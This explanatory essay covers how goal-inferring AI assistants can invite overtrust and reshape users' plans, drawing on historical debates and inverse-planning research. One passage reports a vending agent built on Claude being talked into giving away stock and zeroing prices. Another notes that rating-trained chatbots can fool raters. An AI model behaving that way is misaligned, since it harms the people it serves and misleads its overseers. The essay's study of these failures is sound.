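# How assistive AI can serve people's goals without inviting overtrust or reshaping their plans

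## What is an assistant that infers goals, and why might it change them?

An assistant that infers goals is a computer program that estimates what a person is trying to achieve and then helps with it. It bases its estimate on evidence such as the wording of a request, earlier messages, the pages the person reads, or the way they push a joystick. Researchers call this goal inference. It is used in chatbots that answer questions and draft text, in software agents that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, and in assistive robots, such as a motorised arm that a disabled person steers together with a program. An assistant that infers goals can help faster and better than one that follows instructions literally, since people seldom spell out everything they want. But it acts on its own estimate of a person's goals, and it serves some goals much better than others. People who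 work with it day after day may come to trust it beyond its ability, or start to choose goals it handles well over goals they care about more.

### Request, plan and aim

In an invented example, Joan, who is retired, wants to write a history of the street where she has lived for forty years. She plans to base it on interviews with a dozen elderly neighbours, and she has an AI assistant to help her. She asks it to find out what happened in the bakery fire. The request is part of her plan for a chapter in which three neighbours will each tell the story of that night, and she needs a date and a few firm facts for it. The plan serves her aim, which is to record, while there is still somebody to ask, how people on the street lived and talked.

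Joan's request states neither her plan nor her aim. A novelist or the baker's grandson could have typed the same words, and a chapter on the bakery could be part of a campaign to save the building. An assistant that has only the request must guess the plan and the aim, because they determine whether a good answer is one date or twenty articles, the coroner's findings or the gossip. Even a strictly literal answer is a guess that she needs nothing more. Joan could explain herself, which would help, but explaining takes time, and people often discover what they are after only by working at it. On the first day, Joan might not have thought to mention how her neighbours talk.

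Joan's assistant is excellent with digitised newspapers and poor with recorded dialect. When she asks about the fire, it finds nine reports, the names of the injured and a photograph within a minute. Its transcript of an hour of tape with the baker's niece has many gaps and replaces local words with standard ones, and Joan spends an evening correcting it. Nobody suggests that she change anything, but the following week she sends off four more newspaper questions and puts off an interview. By spring, one of the neighbours has died, and her outline follows the events that the papers covered, such as the fire, a tram strike and a bigamy trial, with occasional quotations from neighbours. The papers didn't record who minded whose children or what people called the back lane, and those subjects have nearly dropped out of the book.

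Inferring a person's goal can also push them toward it. The assistant treats Joan's requests as evidence of what she wants. A month of questions about newspapers is good evidence that she is writing a newspaper history, so it offers her more newspapers. By then, her goal may have changed to match the inference.

### Overtrust, overreliance and adaptation of aims

Overtrust means believing that a system is more capable than it is, or that it serves the user's interests more than it does. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* defines calibration as the alignment of perceived capability with actual performance, so users who overestimate a system's capability overtrust it. Users can also overtrust a system whose capability they judge correctly. For example, a shopper may know how skilled a shopping assistant is but never suspect that a retailer pays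 for its recommendations.

Overreliance means acting on a system's output when one's own judgement or another source would have served better. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, treat it as a behaviour rather than a feeling. Their example is a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite knowing enough to refuse it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, use the older term "misuse" and pair it with "disuse", the opposite failure of rejecting automation that could have helped.

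Adaptation of aims is a change in what a person sets out to do, caused by what the assistant does well or badly. The change isn't necessarily a loss. The term covers more than what philosophers call adaptive preferences, which people form by coming to value options less because they are hard or impossible to get.

Overtrust, overreliance and a changed goal can each occur without the others. Suppose Joan wrongly believes that the assistant's transcripts are accurate, but types out the tapes herself because she likes hearing the voices again. She overtrusts the assistant but does not overrely on it. Now suppose she knows the transcripts are bad, but pastes one in unchecked because she has promised a chapter by Friday. She is overrelying on the assistant even though she knows its flaws. Ibrahim and colleagues trace overreliance to mistaken trust or expectations, but they also note that people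 rely on systems to save time or effort, which is enough to explain what Joan does here. In the original story, her aim changes even though she makes neither mistake. She correctly judges how well the assistant handles newspapers and dialect, and she checks what it finds, which is right.

This means that correcting people's trust may not solve the whole problem. *Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) argues that an AI meant to advance human goals will often need to gauge people's overtrust and counter it. Joan's assistant could do that flawlessly, marking every doubtful word in every transcript, but this would give her another reason to turn to the newspapers, because knowing accurately what the assistant can do is part of what changes her plans.

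Joan's case also doesn't fit the more familiar idea of an assistant going astray. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and software agents, includes a category for agents whose behaviour drifts over time from their role or from what the user currently wants. In one example, people talked a vending agent built on the language model Claude into giving away items and setting prices to zero over three weeks, until the venture went broke. Joan, however, is the one who drifted, while her assistant stayed the same. The taxonomy's category of dependency comes closer, since it covers people who hand over tasks they used to manage and may lose the skill. But Joan has stopped arranging interviews even though she can still conduct them as well as ever.

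*When History Overrides Intent* (2026) connects autonomy with the pursuit of goals that people themselves endorse. It argues that keeping the final say over whether to use something an AI has made does not by itself establish control over what that thing then does. Joan had the final say over each search and each paragraph, but none of those small decisions was about whether she would endorse the resulting book.

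### The dispute over software agents

The worry is much older than chatbots. In the 1990s Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the MIT Media Lab, was building programs she called software agents. Ben Shneiderman, who ran the human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, thought they were a mistake. The two debated in public in January and March 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) printed the exchange.

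An agent in Maes's sense has information about its user's habits and interests, acts without being asked, keeps running while the user does other things, and adjusts as the user's interests change. Letizia, one of her laboratory's agents, performed a simple form of goal inference by extracting common keywords from the web pages a person visited and searching ahead through the links on the current page for matches. Maes argued for such agents on the grounds that people were overloaded. The web was vast, disorganized and constantly changing, most of its new users had no training, and the number of things to keep track of kept growing. She argued that people in that position delegate, as a busy professor delegates to students.

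Shneiderman argued for direct manipulation, his 1982 term for interfaces in which people point at what they want, see the effect at once and can reverse it. His FilmFinder showed about 1,500 films as dots on a chart, which viewers could filter with sliders for length or year. In the written positions for the March debate, published as *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), he doubted that a program could so easily determine what its users intended. On stage he repeatedly argued that people who can see and predict what a system does can take responsibility for the results, and that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents lets them avoid it.

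In one demonstration, Shneiderman showed the records of 4,700 young offenders plotted on a single screen, where some odd yellow lines stood out. His team at first suspected a bug, but clicking on the lines revealed drug busts in which police had brought in groups of youths from one county on the same day. Shneiderman argued that nobody could program an agent to anticipate everything an eye picks up in a tenth of a second. His example also suggests that people find new questions to pursue by looking at more than they asked for, and that an agent working from their past interests shows them less of this extra material.

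Maes and Shneiderman ended the debate closer than they began. Maes had written that direct manipulation would have to give way to delegation, but in the debate she called the two complementary and said that users must understand an agent's limits and be able to take back control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", accepting that adaptive algorithms might do good below the surface, provided that what the user sees stays predictable. Maes also confined her own work to tasks where a mistake does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong web page. That is a sensible limit on errors, but it doesn't protect against drift, which can happen through low-stakes tasks like Joan's newspaper searches.

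*How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (2026) tested part of this disagreement in an experiment. It compared help that people requested with a button, help that arrived automatically after a period of inactivity, and a control group. All the groups made similar progress on the task, but the people who received unrequested help had a better impression of the AI. Maes would find this somewhat reassuring, but Shneiderman would have some reason for suspicion, since the better impression did not come with better results. However, the participants had set the inactivity period themselves, so they had some control over even the unrequested help.

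### Lanier's objection

Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, argued in his mid-1990s essay *Agents of Alienation* that people diminish themselves to make agents look smart. He thought this was worse than agents taking control away. He also described practical faults. Advertisers would learn to bribe or hack agents. An agent's model of a person would be cartoonish and self-confirming. It would classify someone interested in Balinese ritual as interested in travel, then offer them a travel game show. Lanier allowed that believers could always answer such complaints by imagining a better agent, and these faults were not what angered him. He was angry about the way people diminish themselves, which he described in five steps.

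1. A person defers to the program because it has a name for being smart and autonomous.
2. Having credited it with autonomy, the person begins to think of it as something like a human being.
3. The comparison then works in reverse, and the person begins to think of themselves as something like the computer.
4. The computer, unlike a teddy bear, is made of somebody's ideas, and the person keeps to the categories those ideas allow without noticing the loss. Music turns into MIDI, a digital format that stores it as separate notes and timings.
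5. If the program is an agent, it also contains a model of its user, and the user unconsciously keeps to behaviour that fits the model.

In the terms used above, the sequence starts with overtrust and ends with adaptation of aims. Lanier supported it with observation but no measurements. He told readers to find an owner of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, and watch them change their note-taking to suit it. The middle of the sequence looks the weakest, because adaptation does not seem to need it. Joan, for example, never mistakes her assistant for a person or herself for a machine.

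Lanier's second essay, *My Problem with Agents* (*Wired*, November 1996), describes a simpler mechanism. Lanier feared that people would gradually adjust their lives to whatever an agent's database could represent, because that would be easiest. He compared this to the way many people already arrange their finances to get a good credit rating from a crude database, without thinking that the database is clever or that it resembles them. Talbott (1996), discussing the column in the newsletter *NetFuture*, added that people stop noticing a machine's limits once they have adjusted to them. He also recalled computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum's remark that the design and use of news databases had begun to affect what counts as history. Joan's book is a small example of this kind of influence.

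Lanier anticipated the suggestion that users could inspect and edit an agent's profile of them. He wrote that this would satisfy him entirely, but that the result would no longer be an agent. On his account, the same program can be an agent or an ordinary filter, depending on whether the user makes allowances for it or takes responsibility for understanding and changing what it does. This is partly a dispute about the word "agent". Maes's own design principles included making the user model available to the user, which Shneiderman applauded, and Maes still called the result an agent. Whatever the program is called, an open profile protects only the people who look at it, and it may not protect even them. If Joan's assistant had shown her the line "user is writing a history of the street from newspapers" in April, she would have had nothing to correct.

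In the 1997 debate, Maes granted that the charge that agents make people dumb was partly true. People who leave their cars to a mechanic never learn to fix cars, she said, but they can learn other things instead as long as there is always a mechanic to call. This is a fair reply about skills, but it doesn't address the charge about aims, because a driver who uses a mechanic wants the same thing before and after, a car that runs. Maes came closer to addressing Lanier's concern about aims in an interview with Edge, an online magazine. She said that a program that selects a reader's news risks giving the reader "tunnel vision", with a narrower choice each month. She proposed leaving the newspaper whole and having the agent highlight the articles likely to interest the reader. This keeps unexpected articles in view, though the reader can still choose to read only the highlighted ones.

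The most common reply to Lanier was that agents would improve. He complained that many readers took him to be saying only that agents were not good enough yet, when he meant to reject all of them on the ground that they did not exist. That argument is much weaker now that working agents are common. When he made it, he could point to Bob and the Newton as rare products that had shipped with any claim to be agents. But the reply is also weak, because better agents reduce overtrust only if people's confidence does not rise along with the quality. When Rogers interviewed Maes for *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, decades after the debates, she was still optimistic about agents. But she complained that they were still easily tricked despite improvements to the underlying models, and that misplaced confidence led people to trust answers when they shouldn't.

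Improvement affects the adaptation of aims differently, since it can reduce or increase it depending on which skills improve. Joan's goals drifted because her assistant was good with newspapers and bad with dialect. People who believe in better agents are right that an assistant equally good at both would remove that particular influence. But an assistant that became twice as good with newspapers and only a little better with dialect would strengthen it.

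Lanier also saw a difficulty in telling whether agents had improved at all. He criticized the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a human by conversation alone. If the judge fails, he argued, the machine may have become smarter or people may have become stupider, and the test cannot distinguish the two. Goal inference has the same problem. If an assistant predicts its user's next request more accurately in June than in January, it may have a better model of the user, or the user may have come to want what the model already predicted. Accuracy alone is not enough to determine which happened.

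*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for inferring people's goals even when they plan badly or fail. The researchers wanted machines to help people towards the goals they most value, which may differ from the ones they appear to be acting on, and they named gaps between goals and intentions, intentions and actions, and ideals and practices. Joan's searches in the spring may have reflected such a gap, or she may have changed her mind. Her search history looks the same either way, and the method was not built to separate the two, since it assumes that a person pursues one final goal from a finite list. In the researchers' view, even the most benign use, an assistant that steps in when someone seems to be following a poor plan, carried a "risk of reducing human autonomy", and they asked for care to secure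 the "willing consent" of the people it helps. It is hard to say when in the year Joan would have given that consent, because she agreed to each search but was never asked to agree to a newspaper history.

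## How does a machine work out what someone is trying to do?

The most fully developed method of goal inference is inverse planning, which uses a model of how people turn goals into actions to find the goal that best explains the actions observed. Cognitive scientists use it to describe how people infer one another's goals, and engineers have adopted it for assistants. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first presented in 1998) described a related early approach, in which probabilistic models inferred software users' needs from their background, actions and queries. Prototypes from the project became the basis of the Office Assistant in Microsoft Office '97, which reached millions of users and is best remembered as an animated paperclip.

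Most assistants in 2026 instead use a large language model, which reads a record of what the person has said or done and writes an estimate of their goal. But the older methods express their assumptions as numbers, which makes it much easier to see how an inference can go wrong.

### Inverse planning, step by step

The method has four parts.

1. A prior gives the probability of each possible goal before the person does anything.
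2. A planning model describes what someone with a given goal would tend to do, including the mistakes they would make.
3. The planning model supplies a likelihood for each goal, which is the probability of the observed action if that were the goal.
4. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The result is the posterior, the new probability of each goal.

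In symbols, P(goal | action) ∝ P(action | goal) × P(goal). The posterior then serves as the prior for the next action.

In *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces*, Gori, Nioche and colleagues (2026) give the example of a program that must infer which icon a person is moving a mouse cursor towards, when the person sometimes moves the wrong way by mistake. Suppose there is one icon on each side of the cursor, both equally likely at first, and people slip 10% of the time. A move to the right raises the probability of the right-hand icon to 90%, and a second raises it to nearly 99%. If the third move goes left, the probability falls back to 90%, because one slip to the left is still more likely than two to the right. A model that assumed people never slip would fail at the third move, since neither icon could account for all three. In the technique Gori and colleagues describe,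 the program also places the cursor where the person's next move will reveal most about the target.

The goal a machine infers depends on its model of how people plan as much as on the person. Gori and colleagues note that many different sets of rewards would make any given behaviour optimal. An assistant therefore needs an assumption about how well people plan. Joan's month of newspaper searches is a good plan for a newspaper history but a poor one for a book of interviews. The higher the rate of bad planning in the program's model, the weaker the searches are as evidence against the book of interviews.

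### Reading a plan that fails

People make mistakes more often because they haven't thought far enough ahead than because their hand slipped. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a 2020 method by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, takes this into account. It models a person who plans a few steps, carries them out, and plans again when the steps run out or something unexpected happens.

Each round of planning has a budget, which is the number of possible situations the planner examines before stopping. The program can't observe this budget, so it treats the number as random, with medium values more likely than very small or very large ones. The planning is also noisy, so the planner usually follows a promising path but sometimes strays from it. The probability of examining a particular situation next is proportional to exp(−f/γ), where f is the distance to that situation plus the estimated distance from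 there to the goal, and γ sets how erratic the planner is.

Checking every goal against every possible plan would take too long, so the program keeps a limited set of hypotheses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. When the person moves, the program extends any plan that has run out and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move. It discards hypotheses with very little weight, but can bring a discarded goal back if later moves suggest it.

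Sequential Inverse Plan Search is a program that infers a person's goal from their actions, allowing for short-sighted planning. One test used a maze with three coloured gems, locked doors, and keys that work only once. In one run, a player who wants the blue gem needs to collect two keys at the bottom of the maze, but instead spends the first key on a door that leads closer to the gem, and gets stuck. When the player picks up the first key, the program treats all three gems as possible goals. It rules out the red gem when the player walks past the door to it, and settles on the blue gem when the player opens the first door on the way there. Methods that assume every goal is achievable cannot infer a goal that the person has just put out of reach. Sequential Inverse Plan Search can, because a short-sighted planner who wanted the blue gem would make this mistake.

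In a pilot study, eight people judged ten runs, six of them inefficient or failed. The program's estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with the average human judgement, compared with 0.51 for an older method that assumes people plan expertly but make random slips. In a separate test on runs by five human players, the program ranked the right gem first 79% of the time when a run was three-quarters complete. Random guessing among the three gems would be right a third of the time. These samples are very small, but the method shows that a program can help someone even when their actions, taken literally, would not achieve their goal.

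### Adding language

People also tell their assistants what they want, though often vaguely. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to speech with a system called CLIPS. It assumes that the person works out what both they and the assistant should do, then says only part of that plan aloud.

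Suppose the maze has three red keys, and the player sets off in some direction and says, "Can you pass me the red key?" For each gem, CLIPS works out a joint plan and picks out its important steps. A language model then estimates how likely a person is to describe some of those steps in those words. CLIPS multiplies this by the likelihood of the player's movements and by the prior, as before. It then fetches the key that makes sense given where the player seems to be going.

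CLIPS chooses the action with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible, rather than assuming the likeliest one is correct. In one problem, the player asks it to unlock a red door when there are two, and CLIPS opens the one that leads to both the blue and the green gem. In another, the player asks for one red key but needs two to reach the gem, and CLIPS picks up both.

The researchers compared CLIPS with 100 people in the United States, who each looked at 15 problems, picked the gems the player might want, and said how the robot should help. The correlation between CLIPS and the average rater was 0.93 for goals and 0.96 for help. The correlation for goals fell to 0.74 in a version that used only the words and to 0.15 in one that used only the movements. CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 74% on average, slightly above the raters' 67%.

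These are strong results on small, closed problems, but the raters were onlookers and the player CLIPS helped was simulated. Agreement with onlookers shows that the inferences are reasonable, but not how a real person receiving the help would fare.

### Why the assistant must leave out its own actions

CLIPS also corrects an error in some earlier work on cooperative inference, which let an assistant treat its own behaviour as evidence of the person's goal. The error is easy to make because the model assumes that the person and the assistant share a plan. Under that assumption, an assistant that has been standing still appears to have nothing to do in the plan, when it may be standing still because it hasn't yet worked out the goal.

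An assistant that counts its own idleness as evidence of what someone wants can quickly become overconfident. Suppose a person is equally likely to have a goal that needs the assistant's help or one that doesn't. Suppose also that the joint plan has the assistant stand still on 10% of turns if the person needs help and on 90% if they don't. After two idle turns, the assistant will put the odds at 81 to 1 that the person doesn't need help, even though the person has done nothing. It will then keep standing still and become even more certain.

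Zhi-Xuan and colleagues fix this with the do-operator, a notation from Judea Pearl's work on causation. It marks the assistant's action as an intervention, so the action isn't treated as evidence of the person's goal. In the formula for the posterior, the term P(person's action, assistant's action | state, plan) becomes P(person's action | state, plan). The assistant still accounts for how its actions have changed the world.

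An assistant could easily make the same error with Joan. If it opens twenty newspaper articles on its own initiative, those articles are no evidence that she wants a newspaper history. If she then reads three because they are in front of her, that is evidence because reading them is her own action, but only to the extent that a newspaper historian would have been more likely than an oral historian to read them. A program that ignores its own part in choosing the articles will treat her reading as stronger evidence than it is.

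### Assistance games

An assistance game combines inference and help in a single model, in which a person and a machine share one objective that only the person knows. The idea goes back to work by Fern and colleagues and by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in the 2010s. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, define it with the following parts:

- a set S of possible states of the world
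- a set of actions for the human, A^H, and one for the assistant, A^R
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which θ is the actual one
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive and which depends on the goal
- a rule giving the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less
- a distribution p(s₁, θ), which supplies the starting state and the goal

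The human's policy, π_H(a^H | s, θ), can depend on the goal. The assistant's policy, π_R(a^R | h), can depend only on the history h, meaning the states and actions so far. The score for a pair of policies is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π_H, π_R) = E[ Σ γ^(t−1) R(s_t, a_t^H, a_t^R; θ) ]

For a given human policy, the ideal assistant is the one that makes J as large as possible.

Assistance games are attractive because they reward the assistant only when the person's actual goal advances. This gives the assistant an incentive to learn what the goal is, and none to seem more helpful than it is. Developers commonly train chatbots on human ratings instead, and as Laidlaw and colleagues point out, a rater can be fooled into approving of unhelpful behaviour.

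However, the goal θ is drawn once, at the start, and doesn't change. This assumption suits someone who knows what they want but hasn't said so. It can't account for Joan discovering what she wants halfway through the book, or gradually changing her mind.

Gori and colleagues propose a broader account. They treat the user and the assistant as two agents who take turns, each observing a shared task, updating an internal state and acting. Since internal states can change between turns, a user's goal could in principle change too, though it stays fixed in their cursor example. They define assistance as behaviour by the assistant that is intended to maximise the user's rewards. But they let the assistant have its own rewards, partly because it usually can't see the user's, and partly because it might sensibly favour the user's long-term interests over short-term wishes. The second reason gives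 the designer a good deal of power, and an assistant that discounts what Joan wants today needs to be right about what she will want next year.

Gori and colleagues also explain why it is risky to design an assistant as if the user were just part of its surroundings. Users change their behaviour in response to the assistant, so the behaviour it learns from keeps changing. The assistant may also look better than it is, because the user may have learned to anticipate its bad choices and guard against them. Joan's evening of corrections has this effect, since anyone who judged the assistant by her finished transcripts would think it was good with dialect.

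The two-agent problem is very hard to solve in its general form, and even small versions often can't be solved exactly, so designers must simplify. Gori and colleagues limit their account to one user and one assistant working on a task that isn't open-ended, and they expect it to fit less well as tasks become more high-level. It easily fits a task like moving a mouse, but not one like writing the history of a street.

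### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft study

Until recently, researchers had solved assistance games only for toy problems, usually with a dozen or so possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10^400 possible goals. In it, a person builds a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant that can't see the design tries to help. Placing or removing a block correctly earns a point, and doing so incorrectly loses a point.

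A standard training method failed at this because nearly everything the assistant tried early in training was wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network estimates which type of block belongs at each location and what the person will do next. Because it predicts the house block by block, it doesn't have to list possible houses. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go, then uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions before the assistant acts.

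The assistant also needed a realistic partner to practise with. The researchers recorded 18 building sessions by five people and tried several ways of simulating human builders. Simulated humans that simply maximised their score built much faster than real people and predicted their actions badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The best partners imitated the recordings and also did some planning. As the failed plan in the maze also showed, an assistant needs to know how people actually go about things.

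Sixteen study participants then each built the same house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in varying order, were with no assistant, with AssistanceZero, with a human expert, and with a model that the researchers had pretrained on simulated building and fine-tuned to imitate a human helper. Nobody told the participants which helper they had. On a five-point helpfulness scale, they rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitation model 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were particularly impressed by how it learned from corrections. When somebody broke one or two misplaced blocks, it removed others like them.

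The study is good evidence that an assistant can infer a complicated goal from behaviour and be useful while still uncertain. But each participant could see the finished design as a transparent blueprint, so their goals were settled before the help began and the study could not have detected a change in them. The assistant's expectations also came from a collection of houses. Although it could represent any arrangement of blocks, it would probably have kept adding walls for someone who wanted to build a ship.

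### What assistants based on language models do

Language models can infer a person's goals without the explicit calculation. Designers also don't need to list the possible goals, because a model can describe any goal in words. The models draw on conversations, stored memories of earlier conversations and, increasingly, what is on the user's screen.

In conversation, the useful clues are mostly indirect. *Memorilla* (2026) describes tests in which users hardly ever state their preferences, and a model has to infer them from clues scattered over many sessions, such as an email the user wanted polished. *AlpsBench* (2026) tests whether models can turn past dialogue into a list of memories, each labelled as an explicit or implicit preference. The prompts in *Tailored to you* (2026) have a model write down what it has learned about the user after each session, in as much detail as possible ("has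 fond childhood memories of eating fondue" rather than "likes fondue"), and merge this with the summary of all earlier sessions. With such a design, a wrong guess in an early summary can survive in every later one, long after the original conversation is gone.

Other assistants watch what people do on their computers. Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, built a system that turns screenshots and other records into statements about the user, each with a confidence score. After it sees a wedding invitation, it might record with full confidence that the user has been invited, and with a confidence of 0.4 that they need to buy or rent a suit. It revises these statements as new observations arrive. The researchers had 18 people check statements the system had made from their email, and 76% were accurate, including all of those with the highest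 confidence. In a separate trial, five people used an assistant based on the system for five days, and two asked to keep it.

The confidence scores loosely resemble inverse planning, but they come from the language model's own judgement of the evidence, so there is no stated prior to inspect and no planning model that could be shown to be wrong. The accuracy of high-confidence statements is reassuring, but many of the statements that matter most for helping someone, like the one about the suit, will have lower scores.

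The prompt in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (2026) has a model infer the theme of the user's current task from their last few actions. But a model can know what someone is doing without knowing whether they want help with it. *ProAgentBench* (2026) divides assistance into two stages, in which a model decides first whether to step in and then how.

*Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that uses people's reactions to learn when to offer help. One part of the program monitors the screen and records what the user has been doing, their likely immediate goal, and whether to offer help. If the user welcomes the offer, Coco treats its decision as correct. If they dismiss it, Coco revises the decision and learns from the revision. If Coco stayed silent and the user then got stuck, repeated the same operation or turned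 to AI for help, it later counts that as a missed chance.

Ten people used Coco for a week. The researchers scored it on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both unwanted suggestions and missed opportunities, and its average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. That is a large improvement, but the score measures whether an offer was welcome at the time. Joan, for example, would have welcomed every one of those newspaper reports about the fire. Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce undesirable habits or adjust to passing behaviour.

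In their tests on simulated users, with the model and training method later used in the week-long study, the score for an "eager hands-on" user rose from 0.14 to 0.81, but the score for a "learning-oriented" user, who wanted help only when stuck, stayed at 0.39. A language model played these users, so the result may not carry over to real people. Still, a system that learns from accepted offers could plausibly have the most trouble with people who often prefer to work things out for themselves.

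Some researchers want assistants to look past the immediate task. In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that current systems model what people do but not why. A student who keeps having a chatbot finish her homework may want to learn the subject but have too many other commitments. An assistant that tracks only this pattern will offer to do more homework. The researchers' system groups observations that seem unrelated or conflicting, proposes a motive for each group, and then repeats the process on the motives to find broader ones.

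In their evaluation, people rated the insights from −3 to 3. The insights scored 1.17 for depth, while statements produced by the method of Shaikh and colleagues scored −0.37. The insights scored lower on accuracy, at 1.30 against 1.72. In a separate test, 12 people used an assistant based on the insights for at least four days. Participants judged that its proposed actions met their underlying needs significantly better than the alternative and were just as useful in the short term.

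This approach could help someone like Joan because it looks for conflicts between what people say they care about and how they spend their time. It is also riskier because it makes claims about people's motives. People can easily check whether they use a certain writing program, but it is harder to check whether they prefer it because it makes them feel like a serious academic, an example Zhao and colleagues give. People don't always know their own motives, so they may believe an assistant's plausible explanation even if it is wrong.

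### When the real goal is missing

All these methods can fail when the person's actual goal isn't among the candidates. Sequential Inverse Plan Search and CLIPS both choose from a finite list of goals, and a small calculation shows what happens when that list omits the right one.

Joan asks her assistant for a list of everyone who lived on the street in 1950 because she wants to interview those who are still alive. The assistant considers only two possible goals, writing a newspaper history and making a family tree. Suppose the probability of this request is 0.3 for someone writing a newspaper history, 0.1 for someone making a family tree, and 0.6 for someone planning interviews. These probabilities don't need to add up to 1, though they do here, because each one describes a different group of people.

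With two goals and equal priors, the assistant multiplies 0.5 by 0.3 to get 0.15 for the newspaper history, and 0.5 by 0.1 to get 0.05 for the other goal. It then divides 0.15 by the total of 0.20, which gives the newspaper history a probability of 0.75. With all three goals, each prior is one-third and the products are 0.10, 0.033 and 0.20, so the interviews become the most likely goal, with a probability of 0.60.

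| Goal | Probability of the request | Posterior with two goals listed | Posterior with all three listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper history | 0.3 | 75% | 30% |
| Family tree | 0.1 | 25% | 10% |
| Interviews | 0.6 | not considered | 60% |

The assistant's arithmetic is correct, but Bayes' rule always divides 100% among the goals on the list, whatever the list leaves out. The 75% therefore means only that a newspaper history explains the request three times as well as a family tree does.

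The short list makes the assistant choose the wrong goal and also makes it too confident to check. Suppose the wrong kind of help wastes ten minutes of Joan's time, the right kind wastes none, and answering a question about her goal takes three minutes. With a 75% chance that newspaper help is right, the assistant expects it to waste 2.5 minutes on average. That is less than a question would take, so it sends her every newspaper mention of every resident without asking. With all three goals listed, it would have estimated a 70% chance that newspaper help was wrong, and so an expected waste of seven minutes. Even its best guess, the interviews, would have had an expected waste of four minutes, so it would have asked.

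More evidence can make this worse. If Joan makes two more requests with the same three probabilities, each independent of the others given her goal, the assistant with the short list becomes 96% sure that she is working on the newspaper history. With the full list, the same requests would lower the probability of the newspaper history to 11% and raise that of the interviews to 89%.

An obvious fix is to add "something else" to the list. If this entry has the same prior as the other two and a likelihood of 0.2, the probability of the newspaper history drops to 50%, and the assistant will ask. But somebody has to choose that likelihood by estimating how people with unknown goals would behave. If it is too low, the entry does nothing, and if it is too high, the assistant will keep interrupting people whose goals it has understood.

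A language model is better placed, because it could suggest interviews as a possible goal without being given the idea. But its suggestions depend heavily on the record it has. Joan arranges her interviews by telephone or on the doorstep, and because the assistant handles dialect badly, she has less and less reason to bring it the tapes. Its record of her is increasingly about her work with newspapers, so it has the least evidence about the interviews, which are also the goal it serves worst.

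## Why do people trust such assistants too much?

The best-known demonstration of overtrust is a staged fire, which Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology described in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, but guided half of them badly. Minutes later the researchers set off a fire alarm and released artificial smoke, and the robot pointed out an escape route. All 26 participants followed it, including those it had just guided badly. In smaller follow-up studies the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still didn't leave the way they had come in.

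In a fire, it is obvious what people want from a robot, but an assistant that has to infer people's goals can get them wrong, so people can also misjudge how well it infers them.

### Ability, grasp and loyalty

Users can trust that such an assistant is able to do the task, that it understands their goal, and that it is on their side. Suppose Joan believes that her assistant can transcribe dialect, that it understands her book is about how her neighbours talked, and that no newspaper archive pays for its recommendations. Any one of these beliefs could be false while the others are true. If the assistant can't transcribe dialect, she gets a transcript full of gaps. If it has misunderstood her goal, it may do excellent work that doesn't fit the book she is writing. If it serves an archive's interests, its skill and its understanding of her goal make it better at steering her toward that archive.

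Research on trust usually uses a different division, into ability, integrity and benevolence. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) applies it to an AI assistant built into a platform. Integrity and benevolence both fall under loyalty here. The usual division has no separate category for understanding the user's aims, though a skilled, honest and kind helper can still misunderstand the job.

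### Does being understood make an assistant seem more able?

When a human helper quickly understands what someone wants, that is often a good reason to trust the helper with the task. A research assistant who saw at once that Joan wanted her neighbours' own words would probably have worked on oral history before, and could probably cope with a dialect recording. A language model can have one skill without the other, since guessing her aim from typed requests is a different task from transcribing an old tape. If Joan judges the model's ability to transcribe by how well it understood her aim, she could trust it too much.

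The most direct test is *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2023). Participants searched a simulated town for gunmen, visiting 40 sites per mission. At each site, a program advised them whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected their health but took about 15 seconds. People differ in how they weigh safety against speed, so the researchers compared three programs: one with fixed priorities, one that learned the participant's priorities but still based its advice on its own, and one that learned the participant's priorities and adopted them.

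When the programs started with no good estimate of people's priorities, people trusted the program that adopted their priorities much more than the others. The 24 students in that experiment rated their trust in it at 65 out of 100 on average, against 42 for the fixed program and 45 for the one that only learned. They followed its advice at about 36 of the 40 sites, compared with 28 or 29 for the others. They also thought they had performed better with it, although their measured performance did not differ significantly. In a separate experiment, 30 students used programs that started with an accurate estimate from earlier data, and they trusted all the programs about equally.

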